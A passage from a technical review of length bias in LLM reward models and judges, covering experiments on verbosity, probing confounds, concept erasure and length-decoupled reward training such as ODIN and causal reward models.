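Some prompts were meant to change desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. Those asking for answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of irrelevant detail produced answers that won far fewer than half of their comparisons. Instructions to be relevant or logical raised the win rate above 50%. Other prompts were meant to change information mass, by asking either for only the most crucial points or for thorough coverage of all relevant aspects. The detailed answers did better than the ordinary ones, and the concise answers did worse.

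They also asked 25 people who work with language models to make the comparisons. The table shows win rates (%) for three of the instructions. "Quality Enhancement" combines requests for detail, relevance and logic. The length-corrected column shows GPT-4's win rate without the part that a regression attributes to length. The matched columns use reference answers of similar length.

| Hu and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4, length-corrected | People, matched | GPT-4, matched |
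|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

People liked detail almost as much as GPT-4 did, and they liked the concise answers even less than GPT-4 did, so a quirk of machine judges can't explain the whole preference for longer answers. The length correction also moved GPT-4's verdicts further from people's, putting the answers that people liked best slightly below 50%. We would expect this if people wanted the content that the longer answers supplied, but also if length itself swayed them.

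The matched columns come from AdapAlpaca, Hu and colleagues' evaluation set. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each prompt, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. AdapAlpaca compares each tested answer with the reference from the same band. With this matching, GPT-4 and people agreed to within 1.2 percentage points on all three instructions.

The detailed answers still won, but their margin over 50% in people's judgments fell from 11.6 points to 6.0. Hu and colleagues regard such matching as removing length bias, but they also say that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. A longer reference can also hold more information, so some of the lost margin may reflect content that readers wanted. The bands are also wide. References in the lowest band averaged 146 words, so a very short answer could still be compared with a much longer one. This may be why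 the concise answers continued to lose so heavily.

The same reference answers show that extra length eventually stops helping. The win rate against GPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words, rose from 20.7% in the shortest band to 71.2% at 600–800 words, then fell to 67.0% at 800–1,000 words, although entropy was still rising. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, such as reduced consistency. In this experiment the researchers set the length and GPT-4 had to find enough content to fill it, so length influenced content. Neither graph includes an arrow from length to content.

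Hu and colleagues also used length matching to estimate the effect of preference tuning, by comparing versions of TÜLU 2, an open model, with and without DPO. In the 70-billion-parameter version, DPO lengthened answers from 184 to 267 words and raised the win rate against GPT-4 by 8.3 points with ordinary references and 7.0 points with length-matched ones. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained after matching, though the length bands were wide, so the matching was only approximate.

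The experiments support the idea that both correctness and coverage matter, but they don't establish the formula. Hu and colleagues assume that the two parts add together and do not estimate their weights. The probability that an evaluator accepts a response is also hard to distinguish from quality. Entropy doesn't measure usefulness either. The answers full of irrelevant detail had about the same entropy as the ordinary ones and still lost, so the formula has to count that padding as low desirability rather than low information mass.

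### How reward changes with length

If longer answers win because they contain more, the benefit of added length should shrink once an answer has covered the question. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured how reward changes with length in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They trained reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then trained a small network to predict the reward from the response's token count alone.

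The fitted curve rose in an almost straight line up to about 100 tokens, then became much flatter and in some cases sloped slightly downward. This shape is consistent with the content graph but doesn't prove it. The small network receives only the length, so its curve combines the value of content that comes with length and any credit the reward model gives for length itself.

Where the curve flattens also depends on the questions and answers. In Hu and colleagues' comparisons, the win rate kept rising well beyond 100 tokens, up to the 600–800 word band.

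The last layer of these reward models is linear, so if the activation's component along one direction were exactly proportional to token count, that component alone would add a straight line to the curve of score against length. A bent curve suggests either that the activation represents length on a compressed scale or that the score depends on something else that levels off as answers get longer, such as useful content.

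Zhao and colleagues then alternated between training the reward model and the small network. The reward model was still trained to predict preferences, but a second term in its loss penalised correlation with the network's curve. On Gemma, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 66.4% on pairs where the rejected answer was longer and fell from 80.9% to 69.1% on pairs where the chosen answer was longer. Overall accuracy rose slightly on Gemma, from 66.4% to 67.3%, and fell slightly on Qwen, from 70.1% to 69.8%.

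This result counts somewhat against the view that length is part of quality. If length had been good evidence of quality in these data, relying on it less should have reduced accuracy more. The new reward models also selected better answers. When the Qwen version picked the best of eight samples, its picks won 76.4% of comparisons with the starting model's answers, compared with 73.8% for the ordinary reward model's picks. Its picks were also shorter, averaging 125 tokens instead of 148. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and any bias it had toward longer answers would have favored the ordinary model's picks.

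Zhao and colleagues doubt that the correlation between length and preference should be zero. They note that people usually rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes ask for long answers.

The arithmetic of content and padding shows what demanding zero correlation could cost. Suppose the ideal score is $C$ and someone subtracts a multiple of length to remove the correlation. The multiple has to be

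$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)}{\mathrm{Var}(C) + \mathrm{Var}(P)}.$$

If the variance of useful content is four times the variance of padding, $\lambda$ is 0.8, and the corrected score is $C - 0.8L = 0.2C - 0.8P$. An answer with 150 useful words and 20 words of padding scores 14, while one with 100 useful words and no padding scores 20. The correction ranks the second answer higher, although a reader who doesn't mind skipping 20 words would prefer the first. The error comes from requiring zero correlation between score and length across all answers, when the reasonable requirement is that length make no difference between answers with the same content. Zhao and colleagues' training is less crude than this subtraction because it only discourages the correlation, and the reward model may learn to detect padding.

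### Verbosity relative to the question

A token count does not distinguish content from padding, but a person who has read the question can try to. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators did this for a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons released by NVIDIA. They rated each response from 1 (succinct) to 5 (verbose), relative to the length that the prompt called for. If a prompt asks a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, while "yes" followed by a restatement and an explanation is verbose. A response can get a high rating because of repetition or because of rich detail, so a high rating is not in itself a criticism.

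Annotators choosing the better response were to give this rating no direct weight in most cases. They were to penalise irrelevant detail as a fault of clarity and missing information as a fault of completeness, and to prefer the shorter response slightly if the two were otherwise tied. These rules closely follow the content graph, since they imply that length should affect the verdict only through how useful the words are to the reader.

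The preferred responses were nevertheless longer, by 8.7% for general prompts, 10.6% for science and mathematics, 19.4% for code and 3.6% in the multilingual part. Since ties went to the shorter response, the natural explanation is that the longer ones more often contained useful content. Annotators may also have broken the rules without noticing. In their short written reasons, 31.2% used a word related to length or detail, such as "concise" or "thorough".

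In earlier datasets in the series, the correlation between rated verbosity and rated helpfulness fell from 0.26 in *HelpSteer* (2023) to 0.06 in *HelpSteer2* (2024). *HelpSteer2* attributes the drop to verbosity influencing annotators less than before. In that dataset, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.08 with response length and 0.94 with correctness. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), stylistic factors appeared in only 5.9% of annotators' written reasons, but that category excludes verbosity, which the dataset treats separately.

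The low correlations are evidence against any simple claim that longer answers are better. They don't refute the content graph, though, because they pool answers to different questions. A short answer to a simple question and a long answer to a hard one can both get full marks, which weakens the overall correlation even if missing content hurts every answer that lacks it. *HelpSteer2* also used stronger models to write the responses. If most of these answers were already complete, adding more words would have improved them little.

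### Completeness as a hidden variable

Completeness requires length and is part of quality, so a feature that tracks completeness could be mistaken for a length feature or a quality feature. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They wanted to find features of good reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B's activations. They took a public collection of reasoning attempts from reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3, and selected 1,000 attempts with rewards of at least 2.0 and 1,000 with rewards of at most 0.5. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations at layer 22.

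Some features seemed to separate the classes very well, but Nagilla and colleagues had chosen them for that reason and then measured the separation on the same data. They used the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they form tight, distant clusters. The score was 0.005 for all the features together and 0.79 for the chosen subset on a two-dimensional map.

The median high-reward attempt had 1,211 words, compared with 453 for the low-reward ones. Of the high-reward attempts, 99% had a boxed final answer and 100% had a properly closed reasoning block, compared with 69% and 83% of the low-reward ones. A classifier could therefore do fairly well by checking whether the solution was finished.

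Nagilla and colleagues tested how well these clues predict reward by training classifiers on the text, without activations. They report the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random high-reward attempt above a random low-reward one (0.5 is chance).

- Length alone gave an AUC of 0.60.
- Length, a closed reasoning block and a boxed answer together gave 0.70.
- Words and short phrases from the full text gave 0.84, or about 0.83 after the removal of digits and answer-formatting words.

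They conclude that the separation mostly reflects completeness. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text, without the rewards, did not separate the classes, which supports their reading that the 0.79 came from fitting this dataset.

Their figures support a weaker conclusion than "mostly". The three structural clues account for about 60% of the text classifier's advantage over chance (0.20 out of 0.34), and length alone accounts for about 30%. Removing the formatting words also barely lowered the text classifier's performance. It may have used the quality of the reasoning, the topic or the difficulty of the problem instead. The evaluation sets were small, and the main results come from single runs without repeated seeds or error bars. They give a spread for every cross-validated AUC except the one for length alone. The spread is only 0.02 or 0.03 for the full-text classifiers, but the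 AUC for the three structural clues is 0.70 ± 0.20, a range that extends down to chance.

Removing everything related to length from these activations might also remove the information that a solution has reached an answer, which a judge should use. It would also be wrong to keep the length-related part and call it a "good reasoning" direction, because a complete solution can be unsound. Length alone is a poor substitute for completeness here, since the lengths overlap heavily (AUC 0.60) despite the large gap between the medians.

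### The reply from padding

Defenders of a separate length direction can accept all this and reply that padding adds length without content. A researcher can therefore vary length while holding content fixed, even though the two are correlated in natural answers. Fein and colleagues tried to do this by having a model rewrite correct maths answers more verbosely.

Hu and colleagues tested this most cleanly by pasting GPT-4's answer three times in a row, which tripled its length and added no information. With GPT-4 as the judge, the tripled answers won fewer than half of the comparisons with the originals. Llama-3-70B gave similar results, but with Llama-3-8B as the judge, the tripled answers had a significantly higher win rate. The direct graph therefore seems to fit the smaller judge better, while the stronger judges penalized repetition.

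A researcher can also hold verbosity fixed and change correctness. RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, pairs each correct answer with a version that contains an error, sometimes of a single word, and includes concise and verbose versions of both. Wang and colleagues used it to test two reward models, one trained on the English part of their data and the other on the multilingual part. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each reward model scored the correct answer higher.

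| Wang and colleagues | English | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers concise | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Both answers verbose | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Correct answer concise, wrong answer verbose | 59.8 | 78.3 |

Both models detected errors about equally well at either level of verbosity. When only the wrong answer was verbose, the English model's accuracy fell by almost 25 points and the multilingual model's by about 6. The English model could evidently detect the errors, but its reward for verbosity often outweighed its penalty for them. This supports the separable view at the level of scores. It also shows how the graphs can differ between annotators and reward models, since the annotators were instructed to prefer the shorter answer in a tie.

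Wang and colleagues used the two reward models to tune Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. On MT-Bench, a test of conversations scored by GPT-4 Turbo, the English reward model increased the average answer length from 1,828 to 6,920 characters and the score from 8.29 to 9.24. The multilingual one left the length almost unchanged at 1,830 characters and raised the score to 8.81. So quality, as this judge measured it, could improve without added length. The larger improvement with the English reward model may come from useful content, the judge's tendency to score longer answers higher, or other differences between the two training sets.

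One of their examples shows why constructing padded answers works best for clear cases such as repetition. A user asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, which writes music with letters. The model tuned with the English reward model wrote the tune but also explained the notation, listed software for playing it and gave tips on composing. Wang and colleagues think beginners would benefit most from these additions, but they are padding for a musician who already reads the notation. A researcher building a padded version of such an answer has to decide which reader it is for, and a preference label doesn't record which parts of an answer the annotator found useful.

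## The view that correlated data cannot tell the two directions apart

Sceptics argue that a direction computed from preference data is ambiguous because the labels don't record whether an answer was preferred for its length or its content. We can more easily see to what extent this argument holds in a toy model whose true axes we know.

### A model with two axes

Let $L$ be the length of a finished answer and $Q$ its quality, both standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.6. Suppose the activation is $h = (L, Q)$. The true length axis is then $(1,0)$ and the true quality axis is $(0,1)$. They are at right angles, which should make them easy to separate.

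A researcher who doesn't know the axes divides the answers into better and worse than average and takes the difference of means. If the better answers have an average quality of $m$, their average length is $0.6m$, because each unit of quality comes with 0.6 units of length on average. The worse answers mirror them, so

$$\bar h^{\text{better}} - \bar h^{\text{worse}} = 2m\,(0.6,\ 1).$$

The cosine between this direction and the true quality axis is $1/\sqrt{0.6^2 + 1^2} = 0.857$, so the estimate is 31 degrees off. Contrasting long answers with short ones gives $(1, 0.6)$ by the same steps. The two estimated directions are only 28 degrees apart, although the true axes are 90 degrees apart.

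Testing the quality direction on new answers from the same source would not reveal the problem. Projections onto it correlate at 0.94 with quality, so the test would appear to succeed, but they also correlate at 0.83 with length.

A correlation of 0.6 is high for preference data. *PIKA* measured 0.31 between length and reward. If one standard deviation of length moves the activation as far as one standard deviation of quality, that correlation gives an estimate of $(0.31, 1)$ and a cosine of 0.955. If length moves it three times as far, the same correlation gives $(0.93, 1)$ and a cosine of 0.73. A weak correlation can therefore still tilt the estimated direction far toward length if the model represents length strongly.

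### Why regression gives a different direction

A regression probe looks for the weights $w$ that best predict $Q$ from the activation. The least-squares solution is $w = \Sigma^{-1} c$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $c$ lists the covariance of each entry with $Q$. In the toy model $c = (0.6, 1)$, which is the difference-of-means direction again, and multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ corrects for the correlation between the entries:

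$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w \propto (0.6 - 0.6,\ 1 - 0.36) = (0,\ 0.64).$$

This points exactly along the quality axis, so correlation alone does not prevent a researcher from finding the right direction. Now add independent noise with a variance of 1 to each entry. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ becomes 2, and

$$w \propto (2 \times 0.6 - 0.6,\ 2 - 0.36) = (0.6,\ 1.64),$$

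with a cosine of 0.939. The quality entry is now an unreliable guide to quality, and length provides some extra evidence, so the best predictor uses both. The probe has done its job, which was to predict quality. It just hasn't isolated the quality axis.

Logistic regression, the usual choice for classifying answers as better or worse, behaves similarly. *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (2014) notes that if the two classes are normally distributed with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the ideal weights are $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$. It also proves that the fitted weights always lie within 90 degrees of the difference of means. The two methods differ because $\Sigma^{-1}$ turns the weights away from directions in which activations vary a lot within each class.

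That adjustment helped in the toy model, but it can also move the estimate away from the quality axis. In the earlier steering example, the length axis $(1,0)$ and the quality axis $(0.6, 0.8)$ overlap. If length and quality are uncorrelated, better and worse answers have the same average length, so the difference of means points exactly along the quality axis. Regression gives $(0,1)$, which predicts quality perfectly because it ignores length, but its cosine with the quality axis is only 0.8. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) uses a similar case to explain why logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents truth, even without a confound.

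| Cosine with the true quality axis | Difference of means | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.6, axes at right angles, no noise | 0.857 | 1 |
| Correlation 0.6, axes at right angles, unit noise | 0.857 | 0.939 |
| Correlation 0, overlapping axes, no noise | 1 | 0.8 |

Neither method is always better, and choosing between them requires knowing how the true axes are oriented, which is what the researcher wants to find out.

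In real models, the gap between a linear probe's weights and the difference of means varies widely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared them on 150 probes that distinguish activations from two kinds of outcome. It converted each probe's weights into an activation pattern, the direction along which activations change as the probe's output changes. The pattern almost coincided with the difference of means (median cosine 0.99), but the weights were far from the pattern (0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 in Qwen-2.5-7B). In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), however, logistic regression and the difference of means gave nearly the same direction for compassion and, in Llama, for honesty (mean cosines of 0.94 to 0.99). They differed more for honesty in Qwen (0.80), where the two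 classes overlapped more.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between the two methods' answers, using

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ applies most of the covariance adjustment, and a very large one gives the difference of means. They compared the directions at steering strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that steered best lay closer to the difference of means than those that probed best.

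The concepts tested were truthfulness and sentiment, so the result may not carry over to length. Applying it to helpfulness is also a problem if the judge of the steered answers favors longer ones. In the toy model, steering along $(0.6, 1)$ adds 0.6 units of length for every unit of quality, and such a judge would mistake the added length for better steering.

### Two meanings of "removing length"

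The correlation also makes it unclear what removing length should achieve. In the noise-free model, projecting out the true length axis turns $(L, Q)$ into $(0, Q)$. This leaves $Q$ unchanged, but $Q$ correlates with $L$ at 0.6, so one can still predict an answer's length from it.

Projecting out the difference-of-means length direction, $(1, 0.6)$, leaves only the component along $(-0.6, 1)$. Apart from a constant factor, the remaining readout is $Q - 0.6L$. Its covariance with $L$ is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$, and its correlation with $Q$ is

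$$\frac{1 - 0.36}{\sqrt{1 + 0.36 - 0.72}} = \frac{0.64}{0.8} = 0.8.$$

The removal eliminates the correlation with length and some of the information about quality. With unit noise on each entry, the correlation with quality would be 0.45, compared with 0.71 after projecting out the true length axis.

Each removal achieves a different kind of independence. Write $S$ for the score that remains. Conditional independence, $S \perp L \mid Q$, means length does not help predict the score among answers of equal quality. Marginal independence, $S \perp L$, means length does not help predict the score across all answers. $S = Q$ is conditionally but not marginally independent of length. $S = Q - 0.6L$ is marginally independent of length if $L$ and $Q$ are jointly normal, and otherwise only uncorrelated with it. But among equally good answers, this score falls as length rises.

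As the example of content and padding showed, a reward model that is required to be marginally independent of length can rank a worse answer above a better one. If $Q$ really is the quality of the answers, the reward model should be independent of length given $Q$, and the subtraction is a mistake.

But $Q$ may be only what annotators say about quality. Suppose an answer's real merit $G$ has nothing to do with its length, and the annotators' judgement is

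$$Q = 0.6L + 0.8G.$$

If $G$ is standardised too, $Q$ still has a standard deviation of 1 and still correlates with $L$ at 0.6. Then $Q - 0.6L = 0.8G$, so the subtraction that damaged quality in the first reading recovers real merit perfectly in the second. The activations, lengths and labels can have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases, so no amount of such data can show which reading is true. This is the strongest part of the sceptical case, and an exact regression on the labels would only reproduce the annotators' bias.

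Many erasure methods aim for the marginal kind. EleutherAI, a research group, showed that neutralising the difference-of-means direction is necessary and sufficient to remove everything a linear classifier could use to detect a two-valued concept. EleutherAI also gives a version that subtracts the part of each activation that the example's concept label predicts. In the toy model, this version turns $(L, Q)$ into $(0, Q - 0.6L)$, the same readout as before.

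Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, draw a related distinction between encoding a concept and relying on it. They argue that a reward model may detect that a response agrees with the user but shouldn't score it higher for that reason. Applied to length, this means that a reward model can encode length as long as changing the length alone would not change the score. They also found that linear erasure can leave information about a concept in the covariance of the activations, which a quadratic classifier can recover, so even zero correlation with length would not guarantee that the information about length was gone.

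### The theorem and the absent concept

The sceptical argument largely comes from Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They consider how to remove a concept from a model when the concept is correlated with the model's main task. Researchers already knew that a probe will use correlated features when they improve its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can use such features even without any gain in accuracy.

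Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the closest examples. Suppose a probe separates two long answers, at $(L, Q) = (1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, from two short ones, at $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. Length alone separates them perfectly, with the closest answers 1 from the boundary. Tilting the probe to $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ increases that distance to 1.41, because quality has the same sign as length in the answers that were closest. The max-margin length probe therefore gives quality as much weight as length. Projecting out this direction leaves a readout proportional to $Q - L$, which mixes length and quality.

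The theorem requires the concept's own features to separate the classes perfectly and the task's features to point toward the correct class for the examples closest to the boundary. When both conditions hold, the probe will give some weight to the task's features, and removing the probe's direction will damage those features. The theorem doesn't establish how large that weight is, and in practice it may be small.

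Their experiments varied the correlation. They measured it by $\kappa$, the share of examples in which the concept label and the task label agree, so 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. In their synthetic dataset, the concept was length, and the task was to tell whether a sentence of ten random words was made of number words such as "fifteen". To make length correlate with the task, they added the word "pad" ten times to sentences with number words.

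They first trained a task classifier on sentences that all had the same length label, so representing length would not help it with the task. They then trained a probe to read length from the classifier's internal representation. At $\kappa = 0.5$, the probe was right about half the time, which correctly indicated that length was absent. As $\kappa$ rose, the probe became more accurate by using the number-word feature as a substitute, although the representation still had no length feature. They found the same with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, when the task was to detect contradictions between sentences and the absent concept was whether a sentence contained words such as "never".

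In the toy model, if $L$ and $Q$ are jointly normal and an activation contains only $L$, a probe trained to recognise above-average quality would still be right 70% of the time. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence of a quality direction, so a quality probe's accuracy isn't much evidence of one unless it beats a length-only baseline.

The experiments also included a representation that did contain the concept. The probe was about 94.5% accurate when the concept and the task were uncorrelated, and more accurate when they were correlated, because it was also using the task's features. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a probe's direction represents only the concept. Kumar and colleagues also found that repeated null-space projection could destroy the main task's accuracy, and did so faster at higher correlations.

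These models were small by current standards, and the concepts had only two values, but later work has found similar behaviour elsewhere. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear concept probes are often highly accurate while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but aren't necessary for it.

### What later work has answered

One reply is that the failures Kumar and colleagues report come partly from how success is measured. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, imagine a language with only two verb forms, the singular "goes" and the plural "walk". In that language, the choice of verb reveals the grammatical number. Even after erasing exactly the right axis for number, all 0.88 bits of information about number can still be recovered from the verb. A test that requires this information to fall to zero therefore requires erasing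 the verb's identity too.

Guerner and colleagues therefore test an erasure on artificial combinations, which join the number component of one representation to the remaining components of another, drawn independently. In the toy model, this means combining one answer's length with another's quality. The correlation disappears, and projecting out the true length axis leaves no information about length, as it should. By this measure, a single dimension held a large share of the information about number in English verbs, and erasing it left other information relatively intact. But the measure doesn't transfer easily to helpfulness, because it requires a concept label for each possible next word, and helpfulness is a property of a whole answer.

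Others have tried to reduce the damage from removal. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) studies how to keep more of the useful information that earlier linear methods remove, while still preventing any linear classifier from detecting the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested non-linear erasure on Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies, with gender as the concept and profession as the task. After erasure, three types of non-linear probe identified gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, against 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. The same probes still identified profession with 73% to 75% accuracy, so the collapse that Kumar and colleagues observed is avoidable.

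Some loss is unavoidable if the goal is marginal independence from length. Any score that is uncorrelated with length, whether or not a linear method produced it, can have a correlation with quality of at most $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between length and quality. This limit is 0.8 for $\rho = 0.6$, as found above, and 0.95 for $\rho = 0.31$, a loss many developers would accept.

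Reversing the regression answers the sceptic more directly. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) uses an encoding probe, which predicts the activations from known features and can control for correlations between those features. In the toy model, regressing each entry of the activation on $L$ and $Q$ together recovers $(1,0)$ for length and $(0,1)$ for quality, on average, even with noise in the activations. Correlated data can therefore identify both directions if the researcher has measured length and quality accurately and has left out no other relevant feature.

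Those conditions are hard to meet. Unlike token counts, which are exact, quality labels are noisy. If half the variance of the quality labels is noise, the reversed regression gives a length direction of about $(1, 0.37)$, because it attributes to length some of the quality that the labels miss. The quality direction still points the right way but has a smaller magnitude. Leaving out a variable such as completeness, which correlated with both length and reward in Nagilla and colleagues' data, could bias either direction. *Beyond Decodability* also acknowledges that its method is observational, meaning that it doesn't intervene on the model.

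Correlated data can identify a direction under the right assumptions, so the sceptic's conclusion is too strong as a general rule. But those assumptions are about label bias and missing variables, and the same data can't confirm them.

### Breaking the correlation

The sceptic will accept data in which length and quality are uncorrelated, with enough short good answers and long bad ones to balance the rest. In the toy model, the difference of means then points exactly along the quality axis, and so does regression, with or without noise. Conditional and marginal removal also become the same.

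*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested probes designed to tell a model's true statements from its false ones. On responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, most earlier probes achieved an AUC of 0.86 to 0.94. On a second dataset, where truth no longer went with complying with the prompt, every earlier probe scored below chance except one that gave inverted results throughout. The earlier probes seem to have relied heavily on compliance, which was not apparent from their original scores. A new probe, trained to avoid such confounds, separated true from false perfectly on the second dataset, so the failures don't show that a truth direction is impossible to find.

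The alternative is to intervene where the competing explanations predict different results. As with the two causal graphs, padding can distinguish the two readings of the annotators' judgement $Q$, even though both fit the original data equally well. Adding one unit of length should leave $Q$ unchanged if it depends only on content, and raise it by 0.6 if $Q = 0.6L + 0.8G$. Kumar and colleagues did something similar in their synthetic dataset. They added or removed the "pad" words and measured how much the task classifier's prediction changed.

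The same approach can test a direction. Padding an answer moves the toy activation along $(1,0)$, while improving it at constant length moves it along $(0,1)$. One unit of padding raises the projection onto the difference-of-means quality direction by 0.51, and one unit of improvement raises it by 0.86. These two numbers measure how much the direction encodes length and quality. Padding an answer is easy, but improving it without changing its length requires an independent standard of quality, such as a proof that someone has checked.

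## Whether length can be removed while quality judgements stay intact

Developers can train a reward model to keep length in a part they later discard, or edit a reward model that is already trained. Either way, they have to choose between marginal and conditional independence from length.

### Training length into a separate head

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two linear heads that read the same activation $h$. One computes a quality reward $r^Q = w_Q^\top h$ and the other a length reward $r^L = w_L^\top h$. During training, the score is the sum of the two. Afterwards, the researchers discard the length head and use only $r^Q$ to tune the generating model.

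The training loss has three parts:

- The ranking loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to $r^Q + r^L$. The length head can therefore account for whatever credit the labels give to longer answers.
- The length loss is $|\rho(r^Q, \ell)| - \rho(r^L, \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the token count and $\rho$ is the correlation across a training batch. Its minimum is −1, when the length head follows length perfectly and the quality head has no correlation with it.
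- The orthogonality loss is $|w_Q^\top w_L|$, which is zero when the two heads' weights are at right angles.

A quality head with zero weights would satisfy the last two losses trivially, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights to prevent this.

The model started from Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chat model, and was trained on 22,065 pairs of answers from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. In 66% of the test pairs, the preferred answer was the longer one.

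| | Ordinary reward model | Length loss only | Both extra losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of score with length (Kendall's $\tau$) | 0.422 | −0.04 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy, preferred answer longer | 86.8% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy, preferred answer shorter | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.4% |

The correlation with length almost vanished and accuracy fell by less than one point, but the last two rows show that much of the preference for longer answers survived. When annotators preferred the shorter answer, the quality head still scored the longer one higher more often than not. Since annotators preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, the accuracies in these rows imply that the quality head scored it higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model.

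A preference for longer answers can remain even when the correlation between score and length is zero, because the correlation pools answers to different prompts. Suppose answers of 100 and 200 words to one prompt score 1 and 2, and answers of 300 and 400 words to another prompt score 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation across all four answers is zero, yet the longer answer to each prompt scores one point higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so training can lower every score for prompts that tend to get long answers without changing any comparison.

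With the length head discarded, tuning with the quality head still gave better answers than tuning with the ordinary reward model, even at similar average lengths. Chen and colleagues used each to tune Vicuna-7B, and GPT-4 compared the results with the untuned model on 300 open-ended prompts. Since GPT-4 may favour longer answers, they compared the best score each method reached at each average length. From 210 tokens upwards, tuning with the quality head always did better, even though the runs with the ordinary reward model also had length penalties and a larger tuning budget. Eight students who compared answers from models with similar average lengths also preferred the models tuned with the quality head.

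The experiment supports the view that length and quality can have separate directions. However, training changed the activations as well as the heads, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn to keep the two apart, not that an ordinary reward model already does.

Scores can also depend on length when the correlation is zero, for example if they rise with length and then fall. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out with a "causal reward model". Ideally, an answer's score would stay the same if its author had written it at a different length. Testing this directly would require the same answer at many lengths, and they note that it is very hard to say what a 100-word answer would have been at 50 words. They instead aim for something that follows from the ideal, which is that short and long answers have the same distribution of scores.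 During training, they sort answers into bins by length and penalize differences between the bins using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure that compares whole distributions.

This consequence follows only if the part of an answer that length does not affect is itself independent of length. If useful content makes answers longer, that part is not independent of length, and equal distributions are the wrong target. The unconditional version of the method has this problem because it applies the penalty to all answers together. The conditional version applies it separately to preferred and rejected answers. This allows good answers to be longer on average and still score higher, but it allows the same for answers that annotators preferred only because they were long.

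The clearest comparison of the two versions concerns agreement with the user. Wang and colleagues added the words "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. They then tuned a language model with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 answers agreed in this way on 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional version and 19.8% with the conditional one.

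Neither version was reliably better at preserving accuracy. On film reviews that mentioned music, the conditional version lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 55.7%, while the unconditional one raised it to 88.4%. On shoe reviews that mentioned size, the conditional version raised accuracy from 54.1% to 85.9%, and the unconditional one left it almost unchanged.

For length, they tuned Llama-3 8B with many settings of each method and plotted win rate against length. Both versions did better than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Stronger regularisation also ranked shorter answers higher among 50 samples, which shows that the penalty affected length preference but not how strong it must be for that preference to become fair.

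### Taking a direction out of a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues wanted a correction that needs no retraining and stops length from affecting the score when correctness is held fixed. This goal is narrower than zero correlation between length and score. School maths suits it because a solution can be much longer and still be correct.

Fein and colleagues' length direction $p$ is the difference between the mean activations for verbose and concise correct solutions. The solutions came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which attempted each GSM8K problem 100 times. They also kept an incorrect solution for each problem. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, about as long as the concise correct ones (171) and much shorter than the verbose ones (477). They projected $p$ out of the final layer's activations and measured how often a reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect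 one. If verbosity has no effect, this accuracy should be the same for verbose and concise correct solutions.

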